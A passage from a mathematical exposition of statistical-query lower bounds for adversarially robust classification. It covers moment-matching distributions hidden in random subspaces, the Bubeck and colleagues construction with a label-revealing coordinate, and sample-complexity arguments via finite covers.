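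The spikes now have a width of about √δ, so the chi-squared distance is finite. With δ = 0.01, law A becomes two narrow bell curves centred at ±0.995, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and χ²(A, N) is about 4.8. With δ = 0.0001, χ²(A, N) is about 57. In general, Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the distance by e^O(m)/√δ. Bubeck and colleagues get a better bound, a fixed power of m, because quadrature gives very little weight to points far from zero, where the Gaussian density in the denominator is tiny.

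The chi-squared distance also limits what any method can learn from a small sample. A lemma in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* shows that if A has mean zero, any test to tell P_v from a Gaussian with d/(8χ²(A, N)) examples or fewer has two error probabilities that add up to at least 0.2. For the smoothed law A with δ = 0.01 in 1,000 dimensions, 25 examples are too few for a reliable test.

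Too much smoothing would blur the two classes together. Bubeck and colleagues set δ = 1/m², which gives the blur a standard deviation of 1/m. The gap between the classes is of order 1/√m, or about √m standard deviations, so only an exponentially small share of each class crosses it. Smoothing also blocks a fast lattice-based algorithm that finds v when A is supported on isolated points (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*).

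### How correlated two hidden directions are

The lower bound depends on the pairwise correlation between P_v and P_v′ for two different directions v and v′. Let θ be the angle between them, so that v·v′ = cos θ. When we divide the density of P_v by that of the d-dimensional Gaussian, all the perpendicular factors cancel and only A(v·x)/G(v·x) remains. The pairwise correlation is therefore

$$\chi(P_v,P_{v'}) = E\!\left[\frac{A(X)}{G(X)}\cdot\frac{A(Y)}{G(Y)}\right]-1, \qquad X = v\cdot x,\quad Y = v'\cdot x,$$

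where x is a standard Gaussian point. The problem has shrunk from d dimensions to two numbers, X and Y, which are both standard Gaussians and have correlation cos θ.

Now expand A/G in Hermite polynomials. Let h_j be He_j divided by √(j!). Under the standard Gaussian, each h_j has an average square of 1, and the product of two different ones averages to 0. They behave like perpendicular unit vectors, as the parity functions did. The expansion is

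$$\frac{A(x)}{G(x)} = \sum_{j\ge 0} a_j h_j(x), \qquad a_j = E_A[h_j].$$

The coefficient a₀ is 1. For j from 1 to m, h_j is a polynomial of degree at most m, so its average under A is the same as under the Gaussian, which is zero. Matching m moments therefore removes the coefficients a₁ to a_m, and by Pythagoras's theorem the chi-squared distance is the sum of the squares of the others:

$$\chi^2(A,N) = \sum_{j>m} a_j^2.$$

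It remains to find the average of h_i(X)h_j(Y). Write Y = cos θ·X + sin θ·Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of X. Averaging h_j(Y) over Z gives (cos θ)^j·h_j(X). For example, the average of Y² − 1 over Z is cos²θ·X² + sin²θ − 1, which equals cos²θ·(X² − 1). The average of h_i(X)h_j(Y) is therefore (cos θ)^j if i = j, and 0 otherwise. Inserting this into the correlation gives

$$\chi(P_v,P_{v'}) = \sum_{j>m} a_j^2(\cos\theta)^j, \qquad |\chi(P_v,P_{v'})| \le |\cos\theta|^{m+1}\,\chi^2(A,N).$$

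The inequality holds because every power of cos θ in the sum is at least the (m+1)-th.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove the same bound with a slightly longer argument. They first show that projecting P_v onto v′ gives a blurred version of A, whose chi-squared distance from the Gaussian is at most |cos θ|^(2(m+1)) times that of A. This inequality generalizes the earlier calculation with 3 − 2t⁴. It also implies that an algorithm that projects the data onto random directions would have to try exponentially many of them to find a useful one.

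For the smoothed law A with δ = 0.01 and two directions with cos θ = 0.1, the correlation is at most about 0.0005. If a law matches m = 19 moments, the factor |cos θ|^(m+1) is 10⁻²⁰ at the same angle.

### Exponentially many directions

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Two random unit vectors typically have an overlap of about 1/√d in size, and the chance that it exceeds s is at most 2exp(−ds²/2). Among N random vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than s is below N²exp(−ds²/2). If N is no larger than exp(ds²/4), this chance is less than 1, so some set of N vectors has no such pair. With d = 10,000 and s = 0.2, that gives e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, directions that are all at least 78 degrees apart.

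These directions give the large, nearly uncorrelated family of distributions needed for the statistical-query counting bound, which is |U|(τ² − β)/α queries for a family of |U| members. Here the self-correlation α is χ²(A, N), and the correlation β between different members is at most s^(m+1)χ²(A, N).

The laws on 10 and 11 points match 19 moments, and smoothing them with δ = 0.01 gives α of about 1.8 and β of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At a tolerance of one in a million, a learner in 10,000 dimensions needs close to 10³¹ queries, even after we halve the bound because there are two classes. The laws on two and three points yield a much weaker bound. With the same directions and smoothing, β is about 0.008, so the bound gives no guarantee once the tolerance falls below 0.09. An average over a few hundred examples is more accurate than that.

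The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues puts this argument in general form. Suppose A matches m moments and has a finite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian. Choose a constant c between 0 and 1/2, and let d be larger than a certain power of m. Then there are 2^Ω(d^c) directions with overlaps of at most about d^(c−1/2), where Ω hides a constant factor. A statistical-query learner that outputs a good approximation to P_v needs at least 2^Ω(d^(c/2)) queries, unless it uses a tolerance smaller than about

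$$\tau = d^{-(m+1)(1/4-c/2)}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(A,N)}.$$

Simulating one query of this tolerance takes about 1/τ² examples, which is d^((m+1)(1/2−c)) divided by χ²(A, N). The learner therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a number of examples in which the exponent of d grows linearly with m. The theorem also assumes that P_v and P_v′ differ substantially when v and v′ are nearly perpendicular, since otherwise one output could approximate many members well.

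The main application in 2017 was to mixtures of Gaussians. If A is a smoothed quadrature law on s points, then P_v is a mixture of s flat Gaussians, stacked along v like pancakes. They barely overlap, and about s·log d examples contain enough information to learn the mixture. Yet a statistical-query learner needs at least 2^Ω(d^(1/8)) queries unless its tolerance is below about d^(−s/6). The same paper also used other choices of A, including a Gaussian with a slightly shifted mean and a small polynomial correction near the centre so that it matches many moments. This choice shows that a Gaussian's mean is hard to estimate very accurately when someone has corrupted a small share of the data.

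The same argument also applies to classification, where each of the two classes has its own distribution and the learner outputs a classifier instead of an estimate of a single distribution. The standard Gaussian is the reference distribution for both classes.

In their 2024 paper on weaker assumptions, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the lower bound does not require finite chi-squared distance. Moment matching alone forces a learner to make exponentially many queries or to use a tolerance of roughly d^(−m/4). The proof expands the query itself in Hermite polynomials. Because the query is bounded, the sum of its squared coefficients is bounded too, however tall the spikes in A are. The exponent is nearly optimal for a theorem that covers every A, because a single query of tolerance d^(−(m+2)/4) is enough to solve one instance. Leaving the points unsmoothed therefore does not help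 statistical-query learners, although it does help lattice methods.

### The price of a wide gap

A single hidden direction is poorly suited to robust classification because the gap between the classes is of order 1/√m, and the robust radius can be at most half the gap. For the radius to stay constant as d grows, m must stay constant too.

A cleverer choice of laws would not change this much. A classical inequality of Chebyshev, Markov and Stieltjes implies that any law matching 2n − 1 Gaussian moments has some weight in every interval from one root of He_n to the second root after it. Near zero, neighbouring roots are about 3/√n apart, so these intervals have length about 6/√n, and both classes have weight in each of them. A classifier can ignore a few of these intervals, but not all of them, because together they contain too much of the data.

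When m is constant, an algorithm can use the first unmatched moment to find v in polynomial time. For the class that follows law A, it estimates the average of every product of four coordinates, x_i x_j x_p x_q, and subtracts the corresponding average for a standard Gaussian. Because the lower moments match, each difference is −2·v_i v_j v_p v_q, apart from estimation error. These differences form a matrix with one row for each pair (i, j) and one column for each pair (p, q). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is −2, and the corresponding eigenvector lists the products v_i v_j, which determine v up to sign. The number of different averages to estimate grows only as d⁴, though it is already about 42 billion in 1,000 dimensions.

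The same approach works for any constant m, using moments of order m + 1. Diakonikolas and Kane estimate that a simple version needs roughly d^(m+1) examples and a similar amount of time. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, note that a spectral algorithm needs only somewhat more than d^((m+1)/2) examples and runs in time polynomial in that number. For law A this is about d², or a million examples in 1,000 dimensions. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (2022) analyses another spectral method for the case where the first unmatched moment has even order. This method estimates v as the leading eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data.

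An earlier paper, *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017), allows the non-Gaussian part to have more than one dimension. Its algorithm finds at least one non-Gaussian direction, with running time and sample size that are polynomial as long as the order of the first moment that differs from the Gaussian's is fixed. The paper describes an order above 4 as extremely unlikely for a general non-Gaussian distribution, so a distribution that matches 19 moments has to be constructed deliberately.

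The 2017 lower bound is consistent with these algorithms because, for constant m, it applies only to learners whose tolerance stays above a fixed power of 1/d, and these algorithms estimate their averages more accurately than that. They can still be impractical. With 19 matched moments and 10,000 dimensions, the spectral algorithm would need more than 10⁴⁰ examples. But hardness against exponentially accurate queries requires m to grow as a power of d, and then the robust radius shrinks to zero. The theorem of May 2018 requires both this kind of hardness and a robust radius as large as we like. Bubeck and colleagues achieve both by hiding the same small gap in many directions at once, so that the distances add up.

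## From one direction to a subspace: the robust task and its lower bound

Two points that differ by 0.73 along one direction may be only 0.73 apart. If they differ by 0.73 along each of 100 perpendicular directions, they are at least 7.3 apart, by Pythagoras's theorem. Bubeck and colleagues therefore repeat the one-dimensional construction in k hidden directions. The classes move further apart as k grows, and the hard part is to prove that one can still learn almost nothing about the directions from averages.

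### The two classes

The construction uses the smoothed laws A and B from the previous section, which match at least m Gaussian moments and keep nearly all their weight on separate parts of the line. It also needs k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k, which span a k-dimensional subspace U. To draw a point from class 0, take a standard Gaussian point in d dimensions and replace its component along each of the k vectors with an independent draw from A. For class 1, use draws from B instead. If u_(k+1), …, u_d complete the k vectors to a perpendicular basis of the whole space, the two densities are

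$$D_0:\ \prod_{i=1}^{k} A(u_i\cdot x)\prod_{i=k+1}^{d} G(u_i\cdot x), \qquad D_1:\ \prod_{i=1}^{k} B(u_i\cdot x)\prod_{i=k+1}^{d} G(u_i\cdot x),$$

where G is again the standard Gaussian density on the line. Both are hidden-subspace distributions, and with k = 1 they are the hidden-direction distributions of the previous section. The learner knows A, B and k, but not the vectors.

Every component has an average square of 1, whether it comes from A, B or the Gaussian. The average squared length of a point is therefore exactly d in both classes, and a typical point has norm about √d, which is the scale for judging perturbation sizes.

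### How far apart the classes are

Without smoothing, every component of a class-0 point is one of law A's points and every component of a class-1 point is one of law B's, so the two differ in all k directions. With the laws on two and three points, they differ by at least 0.73 in each direction. For k = 100, any two points from different classes are therefore at least 0.73 × √100 = 7.3 apart.

With smoothing, a few components stray from their usual places, and when k is large some almost certainly will. Bubeck and colleagues deal with this by counting. Let S_A be the part of the line close to law A's points and S_B the part close to law B's, with a gap between them. Call a point typical for class 0 if at least 90% of its k hidden components lie in S_A, and typical for class 1 if at least 90% lie in S_B. Now compare a point that is typical for class 0 with one that is typical for class 1.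 At most 10% of the directions are bad for the first point and at most 10% for the second. In the remaining 80% or more, one component lies in S_A and the other in S_B, so they differ by at least the gap. The distance between the two points is therefore at least

$$\text{gap}\times\sqrt{0.8\,k}.$$

For k = 100 and a gap of 0.73, 80 differing components give a distance of at least 6.5 and a robust radius of half that, about 3.3. Smoothing reduces the radius slightly. With δ = 0.0001, the blur has a standard deviation of 0.01. If S_A and S_B extend 0.03 to each side of the points, the gap shrinks to 0.67, the distance to 6.0 and the radius to 3.0. The blur moves a single component by more than 0.03 with probability 0.27%, and the chance that it does so to more than ten out of 100 is below 10⁻¹⁴.

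A majority vote shows where the extra robustness comes from. Someone who knows the directions can let each of the 100 components vote for the law with the nearest point. To change one vote, an adversary has to move that component by at least 0.36, which is all it takes to fool the classifier when there is one direction. To overturn a unanimous vote, the adversary has to change at least 50 of them, and the whole perturbation then has a length of at least 0.36 × √50, or about 2.6. (Choosing the nearer of the two typical sets does slightly better than the vote.)

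In general the gap is of order 1/√m, so the distance between the classes is of order √(k/m). The atypical share of each class is at most e^(−Ω(km)), because many independent components would all have to deviate at once. A robust radius of order √(k/m) grows without limit if k grows faster than m. The achievable radius therefore depends on how large k can be before the hidden directions become easy to find.

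### A large family of subspaces

The counting bound for statistical queries requires many nearly uncorrelated members, and here each member corresponds to a different subspace. Two subspaces are nearly perpendicular if every unit vector in one has a projection onto the other of length at most some small s. For two lines, this length is the overlap |cos θ| from the previous section.

Bubeck and colleagues find a large family by choosing subspaces at random. Fix one subspace, and let v₁, …, v_k be random perpendicular unit vectors that span another. A given unit vector has an overlap above s′ with a given v_i with probability at most e^(−Ω(s′²d)). There are infinitely many unit vectors in the first subspace, but about (1/s′)^O(k) of them are enough to come close to all the others. If every one of these has an overlap of at most s′ with each of the k vectors v_i, its projection has length at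 most s′√k. Setting s′ = s/√k and adding up the failure probabilities over all pairs of subspaces gives a family U whose size satisfies

$$\log|\mathcal U| \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{s^2 d}{k}\right) - O\!\left(k\log\frac{k}{s}\right).$$

If k is at most a small power of d, the first term dominates and the family has 2^(d^Θ(1)) members, even for s as small as d^(−0.49).

### The two correlations

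In the counting bound |U|(τ² − β)/α, α limits each member's correlation with itself and β the correlation between different members.

The self-correlation is simple because the k components are independent. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

$$\alpha = \bigl(1+\chi^2(A,N)\bigr)^k - 1.$$

This number can be very large. For the two-point law with δ = 0.01, where χ²(A, N) is about 4.8, a hundred directions give 5.8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁶. In general, the chi-squared distance is at most a fixed power of m, so α is m^O(k). An α this large is harmless if the family contains far more than α subspaces.

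The correlation between members with different subspaces takes more work. Let u₁, …, u_k span the first subspace and v₁, …, v_k the second, and write a(t) = A(t)/G(t) − 1 for the relative deviation of A from the Gaussian. Moment matching means that, for a standard Gaussian t,

$$E[\,t^{\,l}\,a(t)\,]=0 \quad\text{for } l = 0, 1, \dots, m.$$

The ratio of each member's density to the Gaussian density is a product of k factors of the form 1 + a. Multiplying out both products gives one term for each pair of sets of directions, S from the first subspace and T from the second:

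$$\chi(D_U,D_{U'}) = \sum_{S,T\neq\emptyset} E\Bigl[\,\prod_{i\in S} a(u_i\cdot x)\prod_{j\in T} a(v_j\cdot x)\Bigr].$$

A term vanishes if exactly one of its two sets is empty, because the remaining factors are independent and each has average zero. The term with both sets empty equals 1 and cancels the −1 in the definition of the correlation. This leaves fewer than 4^k terms.

If the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, all the factors in a term would be independent and every term would be zero. They are only nearly perpendicular, so Bubeck and colleagues split each v_j into a part perpendicular to the first subspace and a part inside it, of length at most s. The second part shifts v_j·x by a small amount, which is a weighted sum of u₁·x, …, u_k·x. A Taylor expansion then gives a(v_j·x) as a polynomial of degree m in this shift, plus a remainder of order m + 1.

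Most of the expansion cancels. Suppose that S has at least as many directions as T (otherwise swap the two subspaces), and pick a term of order at most m from each expansion. Multiplied out, these contain powers of u₁·x, …, u_k·x whose exponents add up to at most m times the size of T. Spread over the directions in S, that is at most m per direction on average, so some direction i in S has an exponent l of at most m. Its component u_i·x is independent of everything else in the product, so its average comes out as a separate factor,

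$$E\bigl[a(u_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)^l\bigr],$$

which is zero because A matches m moments.

For example, if m = 3 and S and T each contain two directions, the exponents of the two components add up to at most 6. If they are 4 and 2, the factor with exponent 4 need not vanish, but the factor with exponent 2 does, so the whole product is zero.

What survives has at least one remainder of order m + 1, and therefore at least m + 1 factors of the small shift. Bubeck and colleagues bound the survivors in absolute value. The derivatives of a grow at most like m^O(l+1) with their order l, and the projection of x onto the first subspace has a length of about √k. Each factor of the shift therefore contributes at most s·k·m^O(1), which is a negative power of d if k and m are small powers of d. The number of terms and the sizes of the remaining factors add up to m^O(k) at most. Altogether,

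$$|\chi(D_U,D_{U'})| \;\le\; m^{O(k)}\, d^{-\Omega(m)}.$$

The same bounds hold for law B. Bubeck and colleagues describe this argument as less precise than the exact calculation for one direction, and this loss of precision limits the radius.

### Choosing k and m

For the bound to be useful, d^(−Ω(m)) has to outweigh m^O(k), which requires

$$k \;\le\; \text{a small constant}\times\frac{m\log d}{\log m}.$$

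Let m = d^Θ(γ) for a small constant γ, and let k be as large as this condition allows. Then log m is about γ log d, so k/m is of order 1/γ. The robust radius √(k/m) is therefore of order √(1/γ), a constant we can make as large as we like by choosing γ small enough.

The correlation β limits how small the tolerance can be, and the smallest allowed value is m^(−Θ(k)), which is 2^(−d^Ω(γ)). At that tolerance, each query rules out at most m^O(k) = 2^(d^O(γ)) members of a family of 2^(d^Θ(1)), so for small γ the learner still needs 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries.

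At a larger radius, the bound covers a narrower range of tolerances. Doubling the radius requires dividing γ by four, which raises the smallest tolerance covered from about 2^(−d^γ) to about 2^(−d^(γ/4)), ignoring constants in the exponents.

### The label-revealing coordinate

At this point the task is hard to learn at all, robustly or not. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate in front of the others. It is 0 for every point of class 0 and ρ for every point of class 1:

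$$\text{class 0: } (0,\,y),\quad y\sim D_0; \qquad\qquad \text{class 1: } (\rho,\,y),\quad y\sim D_1.$$

A threshold at ρ/2 on this coordinate classifies every unperturbed point correctly. The classes are therefore linearly separable, and a linear support vector machine or logistic regression can learn a classifier in polynomial time. Someone who knows the hidden directions can ignore the new coordinate and still classify with a robust radius of order √(1/γ).

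Robust learning remains as hard as before. Suppose a classifier f is robust at some perturbation size ε > ρ, and define g(y) = f(0, y), which depends only on the hidden part.

- If y comes from class 0, then (0, y) is an unperturbed input, so f(0, y) = 0 wherever f is robust.
- If y comes from class 1, then (0, y) is the input (ρ, y) after a perturbation of length ρ < ε, so f(0, y) = 1 wherever f is robust.

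So g classifies the hidden part, and its error on each class is at most the robust loss of f.

A learner for the extended task makes queries h that depend on the new coordinate and on y. Two queries to the hidden part alone are enough to answer each one, with h(0, y) giving the average for class 0 and h(ρ, y) giving the average for class 1. A statistical-query learner that finds a robust classifier for the extended task would therefore solve the hidden task with at most twice as many queries.

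The same idea works with g(y) = f(ρ/2, y), since both classes can reach the halfway point with a perturbation of length ρ/2. The change from easy to hard is therefore abrupt. At every perturbation size below ρ/2 the linear threshold is perfectly robust, and at ρ/2 or above, robust learning takes exponentially many queries. Because ρ can be any small positive constant, and the typical norm is √d, the perturbation that removes the easy solution can be a vanishing fraction of the input's length. (A later section considers how artificial this coordinate is.)

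Theorem 4.1 of Bubeck and colleagues gives the exact form of the result described at the start. For all sufficiently small ρ and γ, there is a family of 2^(d^O(1)) pairs of distributions that lie almost entirely within a distance of O(√d) from the origin and have an easily learned linear classifier. The family also has these properties:

- Every pair has a classifier with robust radius Ω(√(1/γ)) and robust loss at most 2^(−d^Ω(γ)), and O(d) examples determine one with robust loss 0.01, as the next section explains.

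- For every ε > ρ, a statistical-query learner needs at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to find a classifier with robust loss at most 0.01, even if the tolerance is as small as 2^(−d^Ω(γ)).

The proof shows more than the 0.01 in the last property requires, since it rules out any classifier that is even slightly better than chance.

The theorem measures perturbations by Euclidean length, while work on images often limits the largest change to any single pixel. Bubeck and colleagues adapt the task to this maximum norm with a rotation, multiplying every input by a Hadamard matrix H, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose columns are perpendicular. The product Hz is √d times as long as z, and the largest entry of any vector is at least its length divided by √d. So two points at Euclidean distance r end up at least r apart in the maximum norm, and the classes stay as well separated as before. The task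 also stays hard, because removing the label-revealing coordinate moves the transformed input by ρ times a column of H, which changes every entry by exactly ρ. The entries of the transformed data are typically about √d in size, and the largest is around √(d log d).

### The ceiling on the radius

The radius in Theorem 4.1 does not depend on d. To make it grow, m has to grow more slowly than any power of d, because the condition on k limits the radius to about

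$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{\log d}{\log m}}.$$

For example, if log m is a small power of log d, the radius is (log d)^(1/2−c) for some small c. The bound then covers tolerances down to 2^(−2^((log d)^Ω(c))) instead of 2^(−d^Ω(1)), which is still smaller than one over any polynomial in d. The conference version by Bubeck and colleagues takes c = 0.01, which gives the radius (log d)^0.49 mentioned earlier.

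This method cannot reach √(log d) itself, because that would require a constant m, and a learner could then find the hidden directions by estimating moments of order m + 1.

In May 2018 Bubeck and colleagues asked whether the ceiling is a real feature of the problem. They considered tasks in which every pair has a perfectly robust classifier at radius Ψ(d) and the data lie in a ball of radius about √d. They asked how fast Ψ must grow with d to guarantee that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a classifier with robust radius 1 and robust loss at most 1/3. If the answer were close to √(log d), any task with a much larger margin would be easy to learn at least somewhat robustly, and the computational explanation of adversarial examples would apply only to tasks with small margins. The conference version omits this question. The cryptographic task in that version has a robust radius proportional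 to √d, and Degwekar and colleagues also work with large perturbations.

### Removing the ceiling

A later theorem removes the ceiling for the 2018 task itself for statistical-query learners. The calculation below combines results from the two papers, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

Researchers had extended the one-direction lower bound to hidden subspaces before 2024, but they still assumed a finite chi-squared distance. The 2024 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues dropped that condition for subspaces as well as for single directions. Suppose a law on k-dimensional space gives every polynomial of degree at most m the same average as the Gaussian does, where m is even. Place this law on a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace, with independent Gaussians in the perpendicular directions. Let λ be a number between 0 and 1 such that k and m are both at most d^λ/log d, and let c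 be a positive number below (1 − λ)/4. For large d, any statistical-query algorithm that can tell the resulting distribution from a Gaussian needs either 2^(d^Ω(c)) queries or a tolerance below

$$\tau = \frac{\Gamma(m/2+k/2)}{\Gamma(k/2)}\; d^{-\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{4}-c\right)m}.$$

The theorem's statement treats the first factor as a constant that depends on k and m, but the proof gives it explicitly and allows k and m to grow with d. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the ratio is the product of the m/2 numbers k/2, k/2 + 1, and so on. For k = 10 and m = 4, it is 5 × 6 = 30.

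The factor reflects how much a query can pick up from a larger subspace. In the query's Hermite expansion, a term of degree j affects the answer only through its projection onto the hidden subspace. A fixed direction has a projection of length about √(k/d) onto a random subspace, so high-degree terms shrink quickly, but they shrink more slowly when k is larger. (The actual proof first cuts off the far tails of the hidden law, since nothing guarantees that its higher moments are finite.)

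In the 2018 task, the law is a product of k copies of A for one class and k copies of B for the other. Both products meet the moment condition. Every polynomial in k variables is a sum of terms such as y₁²y₂³, so it is enough to check each term. Because the components are independent, the average of a term is the product of the averages of its powers of single components. If the term has total degree at most m, no exponent exceeds m, so each of these averages equals its Gaussian counterpart, and so does their product.

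Now take k = d^0.2/log d and m = d^0.1, rounded to suitable whole numbers, with λ = 0.2 and c = 0.05.

| Quantity | General form | With these values |
|---|---|---|
| Size condition | k, m ≤ d^λ/log d | holds for large d |
| Exponent of 1/d in the tolerance | ((1 − λ)/4 − c)·m | 0.15m |
| Ratio of gamma functions | at most k^(m/2) if m ≤ k | at most d^(0.1m) |
| Tolerance | product of the two | at most d^(−0.05m) |
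| Robust radius, up to a constant | √(k/m) | d^0.05/√(log d) |

The ratio is at most k^(m/2) because it has m/2 factors, none larger than k. Its growth reduces the exponent from 0.15m to 0.05m. With m = d^0.1, the tolerance d^(−0.05m) is exponentially small in a power of d, so the learner needs exponentially many queries even if the answers it receives are exponentially accurate. Ignoring the logarithm, the robust radius now grows like d^0.05 instead of a power of log d.

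The 2024 theorem is about distinguishing one distribution from a Gaussian, while the robust task has two classes, but the theorem's proof applies to each class. For any fixed query, the average under a random hidden-subspace distribution built from either A or B is within the tolerance of the Gaussian average, except with probability 2^(−d^Ω(c)). The rest of the proof, including the step with the label-revealing coordinate, is the same as before. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) extends hidden-subspace bounds directly to labelled data, with a hidden distribution that may depend on the label.

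The 2018 question is about classifiers with no robust loss, but in this task a tiny share of the data is not typical for its class. We can discard that share, which is e^(−Ω(km)) of each class. Because k is much larger than log d, this is far less than the tolerance, so no query in the allowed range can detect the change. Even a margin of d^0.05/√(log d) therefore does not guarantee that a statistical-query learner can easily find a somewhat robust classifier.

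### A check with the original method

The 2018 framework leads to the same conclusion if we replace its cross-correlation bound with a sharper one. For a single hidden direction, the Hermite expansion gave the correlation exactly, as a sum of terms a_j²(cos θ)^j with j > m. A similar expansion works in k variables. We can choose perpendicular axes in each of the two subspaces so that every axis in one overlaps with only one axis in the other, and none of these k overlaps exceeds s. A Hermite term of total degree n is then multiplied by a product of n overlaps, which is at most sⁿ.

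Changing the axes does not alter the sum of the squared coefficients of each degree, so we can compute that sum from the original product of k identical laws. Weighted by sⁿ and added over all degrees, it splits into k equal factors:

$$|\chi(D_U,D_{U'})| \;\le\; \Bigl(1+\sum_{j>m}a_j^2 s^j\Bigr)^{k}-1 \;\le\; \bigl(1+s^{m+1}\chi^2(A,N)\bigr)^{k}-1.$$

When the correlation for one direction is tiny, this is about k times that correlation. The 2018 argument had a factor of m^O(k) instead of k because it took absolute values term by term. That factor was the only reason k could not be much larger than m.

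The self-correlation α is still m^O(k), but only its size relative to the number of subspaces matters. With the same k and m as before and s = d^(−0.25), the logarithm of the number of subspaces is at least of order √d/k, or d^0.3·log d, while the logarithm of α is of order k log m, or d^0.2. The family is therefore large enough, and the counting bound gives 2^Ω(d^0.3) queries at any tolerance down to about d^(−0.12m). This bound is slightly stronger than the 2024 theorem's for these values, but it requires smoothed laws with a finite chi-squared distance.

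Ignoring constants, the new radius d^0.05/√(log d) overtakes the old √(log d) only when d passes about 10³⁹. For the 150,528 dimensions of a small colour image, the old formula still gives the larger number. The improvement is in the theory, where this kind of construction is no longer limited to a logarithmic radius.

*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, November 2026) uses the same technique, moment matching, to prove statistical-query lower bounds for learners that train on Gaussian data and face a different distribution at test time. Even for intersections of two half-spaces, the bound is d raised to a power that grows as the inverse square of the allowed error.

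## Why few examples suffice when computing time is free

The query lower bound would be little evidence of computational difficulty if a reasonable number of examples did not contain enough information to find the hidden directions. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that O(d) examples are enough. This guarantee comes from a more general theorem by Bubeck and colleagues about tasks with a limited number of candidate classifiers.

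### Choosing the best candidate on a sample

Suppose a task is (ε, δ)-robustly feasible. For each pair of distributions in the family, pick one classifier whose robust loss is at most δ on each class, and call the resulting set F. Then for any δ′ > 0, the task is (ε, δ + δ′)-robustly learnable with

$$n = C\,\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|F|$$

examples per class, where C is a constant and the logarithm is natural. The learner computes the robust loss of every member of F on the sample, takes the worse of the two classes, and outputs the classifier for which this number is smallest.

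To see why this works, let p_f be the true robust loss of a classifier f on its worse class, and let p̂_f be the same quantity on the sample. For one fixed classifier, the sample loss on a class is an average of n independent zeros and ones. A Chernoff bound makes a large deviation from the true loss exponentially unlikely in n. A union bound then adds up these small probabilities over all members of F, which is why log|F| appears in the number of examples. With probability at least 2/3, up to a constant factor on the right,

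$$|p_f-\hat p_f| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p_f\log|F|}{n}} \qquad\text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

If C = 4, the right-hand side equals (δ′/2)·√(p_f/(δ+δ′)). The classifier for the true pair has p_f ≤ δ, so its sample loss is at most δ + δ′/2. Any classifier with p_f above δ + δ′ has a sample loss above δ + δ′/2, because p_f minus the deviation equals δ + δ′/2 at p_f = δ + δ′ and increases with p_f from there. Such a classifier therefore has a higher sample loss than the one for the true pair.

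The proof uses only the fact that the robust loss at a point is 0 or 1, so the same proof works for the ordinary loss. Perturbations make the loss harder to compute but not harder to estimate from a sample.

### Searching through the subspaces

For the hidden-subspace task, F contains one classifier per subspace in the family, so its size is at most the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit into d dimensions. If we take one unit vector from each subspace, any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the caps containing all directions within just under 45 degrees of each vector do not overlap. Each cap covers roughly 2^(−d/2) of the sphere, so there are not many more than 2^(d/2) subspaces, which is fewer than 2^d when d is large. So log|F| is at most of order d, and O(d) examples are enough. The label-revealing coordinate does not change this, because the robust classifiers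 ignore it.

With d = 1,000, a target loss of 0.01 and a negligible δ, the proof's constant of 4 gives 4 × 100 × 693, or about 277,000 examples per class. But the learner may have to try up to 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301.

This task needs far fewer than 277,000 examples. A candidate built from the wrong subspace uses k directions in which both classes are almost exactly Gaussian. It therefore outputs 1 on about the same share q of each class, so its error is about q on class 0 and 1 − q on class 1. The chance that it classifies one example from each class correctly is about q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. With 510 examples per class, the chance that any of 2^1000 wrong candidates makes no mistakes is at most about 2^1000 × 4^(−510), or one in a million, while the right candidate almost certainly makes none. So the subspace can be identified with about half as many examples per class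 as there are dimensions.

A statistical-query learner can run the same search by using each candidate classifier as a query and checking whether its average differs clearly between the two classes. A tolerance of 0.1 is enough for this check. The search takes at most 2^d queries, so the lower bound of 2^(d^Ω(1)) can improve only in the exponent.

### Infinite families

Many natural families are infinite, and log|F| is then useless as it stands. Bubeck and colleagues replace the family with a finite cover, meaning a selection of pairs such that every pair in the family is close to a selected one. The learner then chooses among the robust classifiers of the selected pairs. Two kinds of small change to a distribution do little harm to a robust classifier:

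- Moving a small share δ′ of the probability mass any distance raises the robust loss by at most δ′.
- Moving all the mass by at most ε′ reduces the robust radius by at most ε′. A perturbation of size ε − ε′ applied to a moved point ends within ε of where the point started.

If N is the size of the smallest cover that allows both changes, the task is (ε − ε′, δ + 2δ′)-robustly learnable, with log N in place of log|F|.

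Allowing only the first kind of change would often make the cover far too large. For example, suppose one distribution lies on a thin curved surface and another lies on the same surface shifted very slightly. The two may have no points in common, so the first kind of change would have to move all the mass to turn one into the other, while the second kind needs only a tiny ε′.

The hidden-subspace task has infinitely many candidates if the k directions can be any perpendicular unit vectors. Turning them all by a small angle moves a typical point, which has length about √d, by at most about √d times that angle. A fine enough grid of directions has about (d/ε′)^O(kd) members, so on the order of kd·log d examples are enough.

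Bubeck and colleagues apply the covering theorem to data from a generative network, which turns Gaussian random numbers into, say, images. Suppose the network has W weights between −B and B, arranged in ℓ layers of at most d units each, and that some setting of the weights approximates each class. Changing the weights by a total of a changes the output for an input z by at most a·‖z‖·(dB)^ℓ. Rounding every weight to a fine grid therefore moves almost all the output very little. The exception is the output from unusually long inputs z, which is a small share of the mass and can go anywhere. Counting the grid points gives

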